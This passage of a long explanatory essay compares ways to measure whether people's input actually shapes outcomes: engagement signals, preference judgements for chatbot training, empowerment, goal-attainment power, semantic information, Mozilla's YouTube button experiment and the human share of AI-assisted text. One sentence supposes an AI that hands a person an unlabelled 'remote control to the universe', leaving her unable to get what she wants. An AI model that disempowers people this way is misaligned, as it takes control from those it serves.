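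The researchers also tested the scores only against their own expectations, for example that a retweet should count for more than a click. They list surveys of what users valued as a further test, but didn't check the scores against any. The data covered three days of one kind of notification, and all three researchers had worked for Twitter or were advising it. Another platform would need its own anchor, and a bad one is easy to pick. Twitter's "favourite" button would be a poor anchor, though it seems a natural choice, because people also used it to bookmark a tweet or to end a conversation.

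"See less often" is also limited because it applies to one notification at a time. A user can value each tweet she sees and still wish she spent less time on Twitter, and no combination of clicks and button presses in this model would reveal that.

### Using an app and wishing it away

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (2023), the economist Leonardo Bursztyn and three colleagues asked American college students how much they would have to be paid to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while other students kept using it. Active users wanted an average of $59 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. A company could reasonably read those sums as proof that these users value the apps.

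The researchers then asked what it would be worth to have other students give up the app as well. Active users would on average have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave TikTok, and $10 for everyone to leave Instagram. Both answers can be sincere, because a student misses what her friends are doing and talking about only if she quits while they stay. The TikTok figures imply that being the only person without the app is about $87 worse than nobody having it ($59 plus $28).

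Every minute these students spend on TikTok is a real choice, and it shows the company that they prefer using it to being left out, but not whether they are glad it exists. The study covered college students and a four-week break, and students may be especially sensitive to what their friends use, so the dollar figures may not apply to other users.

What people do can also differ from what they prefer when nobody is trapped. *Are Human-Aligned Models Models of Humans?* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the answers people write from the answers they like to read. Suppose 80 of 100 people answer a question briefly and 20 answer it thoroughly, and readers' preferences give a thorough answer four times the weight of a brief one. A program that copies behaviour would answer thoroughly 20 per cent of the time, while one that weights those answers by preference would do so 50 per cent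 of the time. Yuan, Lin and colleagues prove that the two approaches give the same result only if readers like all the answers equally.

They then trained language models on answers that people wrote and voted on in online forums. The more weight they gave to the popular answers, the worse the models became at predicting what people write. Favouring the unpopular answers had the same effect, so the loss came from the uneven weighting itself. A large archive of what people write therefore records their habits, including their haste, and the votes hold separate information.

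### Which answer is better?

Asking people directly avoids some of these problems. Companies that train chatbots show a person two answers to the same question and ask which is better, just as judges compared pairs of clips of the backflipping robot. These judgements are ordinal, meaning they rank the answers but don't show how much better one is than the other. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) proves that even an unlimited number of them isn't always enough to identify the model a person would most like to have.

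They illustrate the problem with three questions. On one, model A avoids a dangerous medical error that model B makes. On the other two, B's answers have slightly better style. B wins two of the three comparisons, but if avoiding the error is worth 100 and each improvement in style is worth 0.2, A is better by 99.6.

The proof needs only two questions:

1. Take two models. One gives a correct answer to the first question, where the other makes a factual error. The other gives a more stylish answer to the second question.
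2. Imagine two people who agree about both questions. Each thinks that the correct answer beats the mistaken one and that the stylish answer beats the plain one. One of them cares more about the error, so she prefers the first model. The other cares more about style and prefers the second.
3. Ask both people which answer is better, for as many pairs as you like. They always give the same replies.
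4. Any procedure that sees only these replies must pick the same model for both people, so it picks the wrong one for one of them.

A thousand more comparisons could add as many as 1,000 bits to the raw count without distinguishing the two people. The square-root ceiling on a signal's value has the same gap, because someone must supply the stakes separately.

The result covers judgements between answers to the same question, and one-bit replies to other questions can still be useful. One bit from each person would settle the case in the proof if you asked which of the two models she would rather have, or whether she would rather fix the error or improve the style. For real chatbots, Whitfill and Slocum think it might take someone weeks to decide between two whole models, which is why developers ask about single answers. The theorem shows that ordinary comparisons can fail, but they are good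 enough if one model is better on every question or if the differences all matter about equally.

Developers estimate how much better one answer is from the share of people who prefer it, assuming that people choose less consistently when two answers are close. This only partly works. People would reject an answer with an obvious spelling mistake and one with dangerous medical advice almost every time, so the shares would be nearly the same even though the stakes are very different. Most collections of judgements also include only one comparison per pair, so there is no share to calculate.

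Aiming for the most bits per judgement can make this worse. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos, 2025) looks for the comparisons whose results are hardest to predict, since those carry the most bits. In simulations with 100 items, a method that chose closely matched pairs needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, while random pairing needed more than 17,500 to rank the items more accurately than that method did. But the method uses the judges' time on pairs that are nearly tied, where a wrong choice usually matters least.

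To fix this, Whitfill and Slocum ask how much a person would pay to replace one answer with the other. An improvement worth $5 then counts five times as much as one worth $1, and they prove that enough of these judgements can always identify the preferred model. Five people gave more than 25,000 such judgements and reported that each took 6 to 10 per cent longer than picking the better answer.

To test the method, Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three questions, so that a person could say directly which model she preferred. Training on the sums of money favoured her model in 90 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83 per cent for ordinary comparisons. When they trained a full chatbot, the two methods chose the preferred answer about equally often, 51.6 per cent of the time with money and 51.1 per cent without. Training with money did better on the pairs that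 people had valued most, by 56.7 per cent to 52.8, but worse on matters of style. These gains are small given that the theorem concerns a basic flaw, and both chatbots did only slightly better than chance overall.

The sums were also hypothetical, and people tend to name higher figures when they don't have to pay. Whitfill and Slocum adjusted for judges who consistently gave larger sums. But they were trying to satisfy a single developer, so they did not have to decide whose dollars should count if the public were asked.

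### When behaviour is good evidence

A defender of behavioural data could say it is still the best evidence available. People may tell a survey that they want documentaries and then watch game shows. Behavioural data costs almost nothing to collect, covers everyone who uses a service and records thousands of small choices that nobody would answer questions about. Twitter's three days of data came from millions of people, while five people made the judgements in dollars.

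Collecting more clicks reduces error when the mistakes are independent. If a single click correctly indicates whether a person wants something 65 per cent of the time, the majority of 101 such clicks is right 99.9 per cent of the time. But if everyone clicks out of curiosity, the mistakes all go in the same direction, and even a billion clicks give a precise measure of curiosity instead of preference.

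Behaviour is good evidence of what people prefer when they know what they are choosing, pay for it themselves, soon find out whether they like it, and can choose again. It also helps if their choice doesn't depend on what others do. A baker can use last week's sales to decide how many loaves to bake tomorrow, because her customers have tasted the bread and paid for it, and because she only needs to predict what they will buy. A video feed meets few of these conditions. It costs no money, the next clip starts before the viewer has decided whether the last was worth her time, and she may be watching because her friends are.

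How someone uses the record matters as much as how people produced it. The students' past hours on TikTok would probably predict next week's hours very well, and an advertiser on the app needs nothing more. A legislator who used the same hours to decide whether students would welcome limits on the app would be wrong about many of them.

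## Ways to measure input that matters

Four cases from earlier sections are hard for any measure of influence: the careful building inspector whose builders submit only sound plans, the careless one who approves 100 plans a year unread, the resident with a 16-setting thermostat dial, and the 20,000 people who send a regulator the same letter. The raw count is 0 bits for both inspectors, 4 bits for the resident, and 20 million bits for the letters if we count the text of every copy.

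Five other measures come from robotics, AI safety, physics, audits of online platforms and research on language models. They are based on what people could bring about, what they could get if they wanted it, what would go wrong without their input, or how much of a finished product came from them.

### What a person could bring about

Empowerment is a Shannon quantity, but the channel runs from a person's actions to what happens afterwards. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, defined it as the capacity of the channel from an agent's actions to its sensors some steps later:

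E = max I(A; S)

A is the sequence of actions, S is the later sensor reading, and the maximum is over all ways of choosing the actions. Empowerment was meant to be a goal that would suit any animal or robot. Sugar gives a bacterium more options, as status does for a chimpanzee and money does for a person. If every action has a predictable result, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of different results the agent can produce.

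Suppose an agent has 100 possible actions, of which 99 lead to the same result and one leads to a different result. If the agent picks among them at random, the mutual information between action and result is only 0.08 bits. Its empowerment is 1 bit, because it could choose the odd action half the time. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) uses this example to explain why empowerment is defined as the maximum mutual information over all ways of choosing actions. Pulling an emergency cord is a similar action, so a passenger has that 1 bit of empowerment even if they never pull it.

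For the same reason, empowerment corrects the raw count's mistake about vetoes. *Empowerment* (2013), a later introduction to the subject, describes the measure as concerning only how an agent could affect the world. The careful inspector could stop or allow each plan, so she has 1 bit per plan even though she never refuses one. Unfortunately, the careless inspector could also refuse, so she has 1 bit per plan too. The resident has 4 bits. Someone who sends one of 20,000 identical letters, and can't change the regulator's decision, has 0 bits.

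These scores depend on which results count as different. Klyubin and colleagues ask whether turning a page with the left hand differs from turning it with the right. If only the visible page matters, the two actions have the same result, but the reader can feel which hand moved. The researchers chose to count results as different only if the agent can perceive the difference. This rule works better for robots than for citizens, because under it a person who writes a will has no influence over what happens to her house after she dies. Later work usually measures the state of the world instead, so an analyst has to choose which part to measure. The student who sent the Federal Communications Commission 7.7 million fake comments could have set its comment counter to any number up to 7.7 million, which is 22.9 bits of influence over the counter, but he had at most 1 bit over whether the agency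 repealed its rules.

Empowerment also counts results that nobody wants. In an example from the 2005 paper, an animal lives in total darkness but can produce a flash that its own eyes detect. Selection for empowerment would preserve both the eyes and the flash, even if the flash was useless. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* describes an AI that hands someone a remote control to the universe without telling her what the buttons do. If it has 1,000 buttons that all do different things, she has about 10 bits of empowerment but doesn't know which button to press to get what she wants.

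A defender of this measure could recalculate the capacity from what the person pressing the buttons knows, as in the password example. If she thinks every arrangement of the buttons is equally likely, then as far as she knows any button could produce any result, and her first press has a capacity of zero. This fixes the measure for someone who knows nothing about the buttons, but not for someone who has read the manual and still gets confused, or whose buttons mostly control things she doesn't care about.

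### What a person could get if she wanted it

Jobst Heitzig of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research and Ram Potham, an independent researcher, have proposed a measure based on how likely a person would be to reach each of many possible goals if she pursued it. They don't try to find out what she actually wants, because goals change and are hard to infer. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) presents the measure as something an AI system could try to increase, and *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives it from explicit requirements.

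A goal is a set of states of the world, such as all those in which the room is at 20 degrees. The capability C for a goal is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the average capability in the next state, multiplied by a discount γ slightly below 1, so C is the chance of reaching the goal, reduced for delay. Her power is

I = log₂ Σ C^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list, and ζ is a number above 1 that Heitzig and Potham suggest setting at 2. Someone who can be sure of reaching any one of k goals has log₂ k bits, as with empowerment.

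The form of the equation follows from their requirements. If the names of goals don't matter, and a goal whose capability stays the same doesn't affect comparisons between the others, power has to depend on a sum with one term per goal. The logarithm makes powers add when two situations don't interact. A dial with 16 settings gives 4 bits and a lamp with two gives 1, so their 32 combinations give 5. The exponent comes from a preference for reliability. Someone who can choose between two certain outcomes has a sum of 2, or 1 bit. If she chooses instead between two coin tosses, each with its own pair of prizes, she can reach any of four prizes half the time. Her sum is then 4 × (½)² = 1, or 0 bits. Her empowerment is 1 bit in both cases, because the outcome always reveals the choice.

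They depart from channel capacity mainly because it takes no account of goals, and also because it ignores human limits. If a person picks the option she wants about 20 times as often as any other single option, longer menus give her the following scores, without any discount for delay.

| Options on the menu | Empowerment, in bits | Chance of getting the one she wants | Goal-attainment power, in bits |
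|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 | 87 per cent | 1.6 |
| 19 | 4.2 | 53 per cent | 2.4 |
| 100 | 6.6 | 17 per cent | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 10.0 | 2 per cent | −1.4 |

A system that maximised her empowerment would keep adding options forever, while one that maximised her power would stop at about 19. Negative power means she has less control than someone who can be sure of reaching one goal and no other. With 1,000 unlabelled buttons, she would reach each goal one time in 1,000, and her power would be −10 bits. If the labels were accurate and she made no mistakes, it would be +10 bits. Heitzig and Potham expect a system that maximises power to label its buttons and make binding promises about what each one does, because people plan better when they know how it will respond.

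They also work out when such a system should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person gives the wrong answer one time in ten, and each step of delay reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1 per cent. If the system obeys her first order, her discounted chance of getting it is 0.891. If it asks her to confirm once, and starts again when she doesn't, the chance rises to 0.964. A second request lowers it to 0.958, because she sometimes fails to confirm a correct order and has to start over. The calculation assumes that her error rate stays the same, but the Claude Code testers missed more of the dangerous commands as the prompts went on.

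#### Bits as a requirement

Goal-attainment power and mutual information are related. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, consider how much an observer could learn about a person's goal by watching what happens, which they call goal revelation. It can't exceed her empowerment, because her goal affects the world only through her actions. It also has a minimum that rises with her power. If N goals are equally likely and she reaches the one she has with average probability p, Fano's inequality, a standard result, gives

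I(goal; outcome) ≥ log₂ N − h(p) − (1 − p) log₂(N − 1)

where h(p) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability p. If the resident gets exactly the temperature she wants nine times in ten, the temperature must carry at least 3.1 bits about her wishes. This is a good argument for counting some bits, because no system can reliably give people many different things if it receives almost no information about which they want.

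The converse fails, because an outcome can reveal what a person wants without matching it. Suppose the technician recalibrates the thermostat by two degrees and the resident doesn't notice. She never gets what she wants, but an observer who knows about the change can still work out her wishes from the temperature, so the outcome carries all 4 bits about them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove this for any rewiring that swaps outcomes among goals. In their simulations of randomly generated situations, revelation, empowerment and power were correlated, but they agreed on the best situation only about half the time.

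#### The list of goals

The careful and careless inspectors get different scores if the list includes suitable goals. Suppose the list has two goals, that only sound buildings go up and that every plan goes ahead, and that ten of the year's 100 plans would be unsound if nobody read them. The careful inspector could achieve either goal, so she has 1 bit, while the careless one could achieve only the second, so she has 0 bits. This assumes that the careless inspector would stay careless even if she wanted safe buildings. If she skips the plans only because she doesn't care about safety, she would read them if she wanted safe buildings, so she also has 1 bit. Deciding between these scores requires a model of how she would behave with goals she may never have had.

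A longer or more detailed list of goals can also change the result. The dial gives 4 bits if every half degree is a separate goal, and 1 bit if the only goals are a warm room and a cool one. The preference for reliability is also debatable. On this measure, someone who reaches one goal 60 per cent of the time and another 40 per cent gains power if the chances change to 80 and 20, but a person who wants the second goal would disagree that this is a gain.

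Heitzig and Potham don't add up the power of different people, as the raw count does with bits. If I_h is the power of person h, the power of a group is

P = −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξ I_h)

where ξ sets how strongly the measure protects the weakest. With ξ = 1, two people with 1 bit each have a combined score of 0. If one of them loses her only bit, the score falls below 0 even if the other gains 40 bits. Simply adding their bits would show a rise from 2 to 41. Heitzig and Potham connect this with the idea that everyone should have some minimal rights, though they grant that the requirement may seem extreme.

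So far the evidence that a system can use the measure comes from a very small simulation. A robot and a person share a grid of squares, with a locked door between the person and her goal. The robot doesn't know the goal and tries only to increase the person's power. In all five training runs it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way. Heitzig and Potham say tests in large environments with real people are still needed.

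### What goes wrong without it

*Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics* (2018), by Artemy Kolchinsky and David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, defines semantic information as the information a system has about its environment that it needs in order to keep existing. Kolchinsky and Wolpert separate it from meaningless information by destroying some of the information and seeing whether the system is less able to keep existing. They measure that ability with a viability function, for which they choose the system's negative entropy. A living body has to keep its entropy low because it can stay alive in only a tiny fraction of the arrangements open to its atoms.

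The value of information to a system is the system's viability, or how well it survives, when the information is linked to its surroundings, minus its viability when that link is broken. For example, some birds hide food in a forest and remember where. If each bird is moved to a random forest, its memory is intact but no longer matches the hiding places, and more birds starve within a year. Swapping rocks between fields doesn't change how many crumble, and a hurricane moved to another stretch of warm sea lasts about as long as before, at least over an hour, so the value in these cases is about zero. The value is negative for a mutant bacterium that detects food and swims away from it, because the bacterium would survive better with the link broken.

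The amount of semantic information is a separate quantity. Kolchinsky and Wolpert describe a creature that has 1 bit of information about which of two equally likely places holds food, and 1,000 bits about its surroundings that make no difference to its survival. Breaking every link between the creature and its surroundings would show that some of this information mattered, but not which part. They therefore consider all the ways of blurring the information and choose the one that keeps the fewest bits without reducing viability. Here it keeps only the 1 bit about food, so about 0.1 per cent of the creature's information is meaningful.

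An agency could apply the same test to public comments if it replaced survival with people's own judgement of the result.

1. Choose the people whose judgement will count, and how long to wait before they judge.
2. Give a panel of officials the real comments on a draft rule, and give a similar panel an equally large file of comments on an unrelated rule. The difference between the results, as those people judge it, is the value of the comments.
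3. Give further panels versions of the real file without the names, the wording, the number of copies or the arguments, separately and in combination.
4. Find the smallest version that leads to an equally good result. What it still contains is value-relevant information, the part of people's input whose loss would make outcomes worse by their own lights.

Suppose the file holds 20,000 copies of a letter and one engineer's report that corrects a cost estimate. By the counts used earlier, the letter's text has 1,000 bits, the signers' names have 400,000, and the report might have 5,000. If a panel does as well with a 100-character summary of the correction and a note that the letters oppose the rule as it does with the whole file, about 101 of the 406,000 bits are value-relevant. The officials would need many panels to detect small differences, because two panels often disagree even when they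 read the same file.

Counting ballots already discards the information about who cast which one. The winner in Taiwan would have been the same if voters had swapped ballots at random. The margin might still matter, because a president who won narrowly may govern more cautiously. Testing this would require announcing the winner without revealing the totals, even to the winner.

The test doesn't divide the value among contributors. If two engineers send the same correction, its value is lost only when both reports are removed, so the test counts each report alone as worth nothing. The same is true of each of the 20,000 letters. The dial settings do matter by this test, because giving every household its neighbour's setting would make many rooms uncomfortable. If nobody minds a half-degree difference, merging the 16 settings into eight pairs loses nothing, so 3 of the 4 bits are value-relevant.

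Shuffling either inspector's decisions among her plans changes nothing, because every decision is an approval. To detect a difference between the inspectors, one would have to secretly swap their towns and wait for builders in the careful inspector's old town to notice. The test would find no loss after a month and perhaps a serious one after five years, so the result can depend on how long one waits.

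### Changing the input and watching the output

Researchers can actually break the link between signals and outcomes on an online platform. Mozilla, the organisation behind the Firefox browser, did this with YouTube in 2022. Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?* collected YouTube usage data from 22,722 volunteers, who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to every video.

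Mozilla's *Meager and inadequate* describes an experiment that randomly assigned participants to five groups. In four of them, pressing a button sent YouTube one of its own signals: "dislike", "not interested", "don't recommend channel" or "remove from watch history". In the fifth, the button was a placebo that sent nothing. The placebo group was needed because unwanted recommendations become rarer over time anyway, perhaps because fashions change, and without it researchers would attribute that decline to the button.

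Research assistants judged about 40,000 pairs of videos. Each pair had one video that a participant had rejected and one that YouTube recommended to her later, and the assistants labelled the recommendation bad if the two were too similar. Mozilla trained a model on these labels and applied it to the rest of its data, which covered more than 500 million videos. In the placebo group, 2.3 per cent of pairs were bad. All four signals lowered the rate, but even the best prevented less than half of the bad recommendations. Removing a video from the history and blocking its channel worked better than "dislike" and "not interested", which had very small effects.

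Even the most explicit instruction, asking YouTube not to recommend a channel, did not always work. After people with that button rejected a video, about 0.1 per cent of later recommendations came from the same channel, compared with about 0.4 per cent in the placebo group. Some people with the button may have gone back to the channel through a search, but Mozilla thought this unlikely to explain every case.

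Mozilla also tested whether people would give more feedback if it took one click. Participants who saw the new button sent about 80 signals per 1,000 videos watched, compared with 37 among those who had only YouTube's own controls. That difference wasn't statistically significant, because a few people sent a great many signals. Among participants who sent 50 or fewer signals, the rates were 50 and 23 per 1,000 videos, and the difference was significant. The easier button roughly doubled the number of signals, but it didn't change how much weight YouTube gives each one.

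Random assignment makes the comparison between groups convincing, although volunteers who install a Mozilla extension are probably unhappier with YouTube than most users. The definition of a bad recommendation is less convincing. In one of Mozilla's examples, a participant rejected a Fox News clip in which Tucker Carlson criticised Canada's prime minister, and YouTube later recommended a Carlson clip about transgender people. That recommendation was bad if she was tired of Carlson, but not if she was tired of Canadian politics. YouTube could argue that a dislike is an opinion about one video, not a request to remove everything like it. Mozilla noted that the two signals with more effect are the ones users would read as instructions.

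Changing a dial at random and reading a thermometer would quickly show that the dial has a large effect on temperature. A randomized test can also reveal a veto that nobody uses, provided that the people it restrains know about the change. If a state abolished inspections in a random half of its towns and announced it, unsound plans would start to appear wherever builders had believed that their inspector read them, even if she was careless. The test should count this effect, because her reputation was preventing unsound buildings.

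With letters, the test measures their influence regardless of where they come from. Suppose the Southern California air board had shown the 20,000 emails to half its members, picked at random, and told the rest only that an item was coming up for a vote. If more of the first half had voted against the fees, the emails would have had an effect, even if most of the named senders had never heard of them. With only 12 members voting, the difference would have to be very large to stand out from chance. Governments can't randomly assign inflation targets or presidents, so the best available evidence for those signals comes from rule changes such as Oregon's.

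### The human share of a text

When a person and a language model write something together, one can ask how much of it came from the person. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, divide the information that the prompt and the output share by the information in the output:

share = I(x; y) / I(y)

Here x is the prompt and y is the text. I(y) is the surprise of the text, the logarithm of 1 over the probability that the model would have written it with no prompt. I(x; y) is how much the prompt reduces that surprise. If a text has 1,000 bits of surprise without the prompt and 400 with it, the prompt accounts for 600 bits, so the human share is 60 per cent.

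Xie and colleagues tried this on news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They asked models to polish a full text, or to write one from a summary, a title or a subject. As they expected, the share was highest for polishing and fell at each step to writing from a subject. They also had three annotators judge which example in each of 1,500 pairs involved more human contribution, and the measure agreed with the majority 95.93 per cent of the time. The test favoured the measure, because they had kept only pairs whose shares differed by more than 0.1. Most of the disagreements came from pairs that differed by less than 0.2.

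In logs of real conversations, one user pasted in a story and asked for it to be rewritten in the second person, and the human share of the result was 92.86 per cent. Another asked for a 50-word description of an animal that was half elephant and half mouse, and the human share was 16.14 per cent. Those figures seem reasonable for deciding who wrote the words.

The measure undervalues short instructions that decide something important. Suppose a model has been given a job offer and is equally likely to draft an acceptance or a refusal. The applicant types "decline". Her word doubles the probability of the resulting letter, so it is worth 1 bit. If the letter contains another 300 bits of phrasing, her share is 0.3 per cent, even though she alone decided to turn down the job. If she asks for a letter twice as long, her share falls by about half. Xie and colleagues found the same pattern in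 their data, where longer texts written from the same title had lower human shares.

The share doesn't count choices among drafts, because it depends only on the prompt and the text. A writer who generates 50 versions of a poem and publishes the best has made a choice that carries up to 5.6 bits, but the share includes none of them. Xie and colleagues say that selecting and arranging a model's output may count as significant creative input in copyright law. They also warn that their measure concerns information and shouldn't stand in for creativity or originality. They don't claim to measure steering, but anyone who used the share to track whether people remain in charge of their correspondence would conclude that the applicant had handed over 99.7 per cent of hers.

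For the same reason, an inspector who approves drafts that a model wrote adds nothing to the text, however carefully she reads. A one-line rule that shapes a million letters contributes a small share of each. If one organiser writes a letter and a program rephrases it for 20,000 senders, each version could have a high human share, but that share comes from the organiser rather than the senders.

### Five measures and four cases

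The table shows how each measure treats the cases under the assumptions above. In the human share row, the veto applies to a model's drafts, and the setpoint is a written rule that the model follows.

| Measure | Respected but unused veto | Rubber stamp | Setpoint | Form letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment | 1 bit per plan | 1 bit per plan | 4 bits | 0 bits for a sender who can't change the result |
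| Goal-attainment power | 1 bit | 0 bits if she would stay careless whatever she wanted | 4 bits with an accurate dial | 0 bits for a sender who can't change the result |
| Scrambling | No loss at first, a loss once builders notice | No loss | 3 of 4 bits matter if nobody minds half a degree | At most a few bits for the whole pile |
| Randomized test | Large effect if builders know of the change | No effect, unless builders believed she read the plans | Large effect | Depends on whether officials count letters |
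| Human share | 0 | 0 | Low | High if a program rephrases one person's letter |

Goal-attainment power, scrambling and randomized tests can all distinguish the careful inspector from the careless one, but under different conditions. Goal-attainment power needs a model of what the inspector would do, scrambling needs enough time for the builders to find out, and a randomized test needs someone with the authority to remove the veto. Of the four measures that apply to vetoes and dials, empowerment is the easiest to calculate in a simple system but the least able to distinguish an alert person from an inattentive one.

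### Whose loss

All five measures require choices that the mathematics doesn't determine. For empowerment, someone must choose which results to treat as different. For goal-attainment power, someone must choose the list of goals and how much weight to give reliability. Mozilla decided what made a recommendation bad, and a language model's probabilities determine how surprising a text is. Kolchinsky and Wolpert acknowledge that the scientist chooses the viability function, so the system itself doesn't determine what counts as a loss.

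They reply that their choice is less arbitrary than most, because nearly any goal requires staying in existence. That defence is fair for bacteria but much weaker for people choosing between two budgets that they would all survive. The resident would also survive the winter at either 19 or 21 degrees, so a test based on survival would assign almost no value to her dial.

Heitzig and Potham avoid guessing what anyone wants, which protects people from an AI system that is wrong about their wishes. However, the designers still choose the list of possible goals. Heitzig and Potham warn that a badly chosen list could lead to "wishful thinking", in which the system credits people with power they don't have. They also suggest that a system could give more weight to goals people seem to hold, and adjust the weights as it learns. Doing this makes the measure more relevant to a particular person, but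 also more dependent on the system's guesses about her.

Judging the loss by the views of the people who gave the input, as in the test for comments, works when they agree. If one person in a house wants 19 degrees and the other wants 22, scrambling the dial may help one as much as it hurts the other, and an average would show no loss. This method also leaves out people who sent nothing. Had the air board ignored the emails and adopted the fees, homeowners facing the cost of a new furnace would have called it a loss, and neighbours who breathe the fumes would have called it a gain. A researcher can report a separate result for each group, but a board voting on the fees has to weigh one group's loss against the other's gain.
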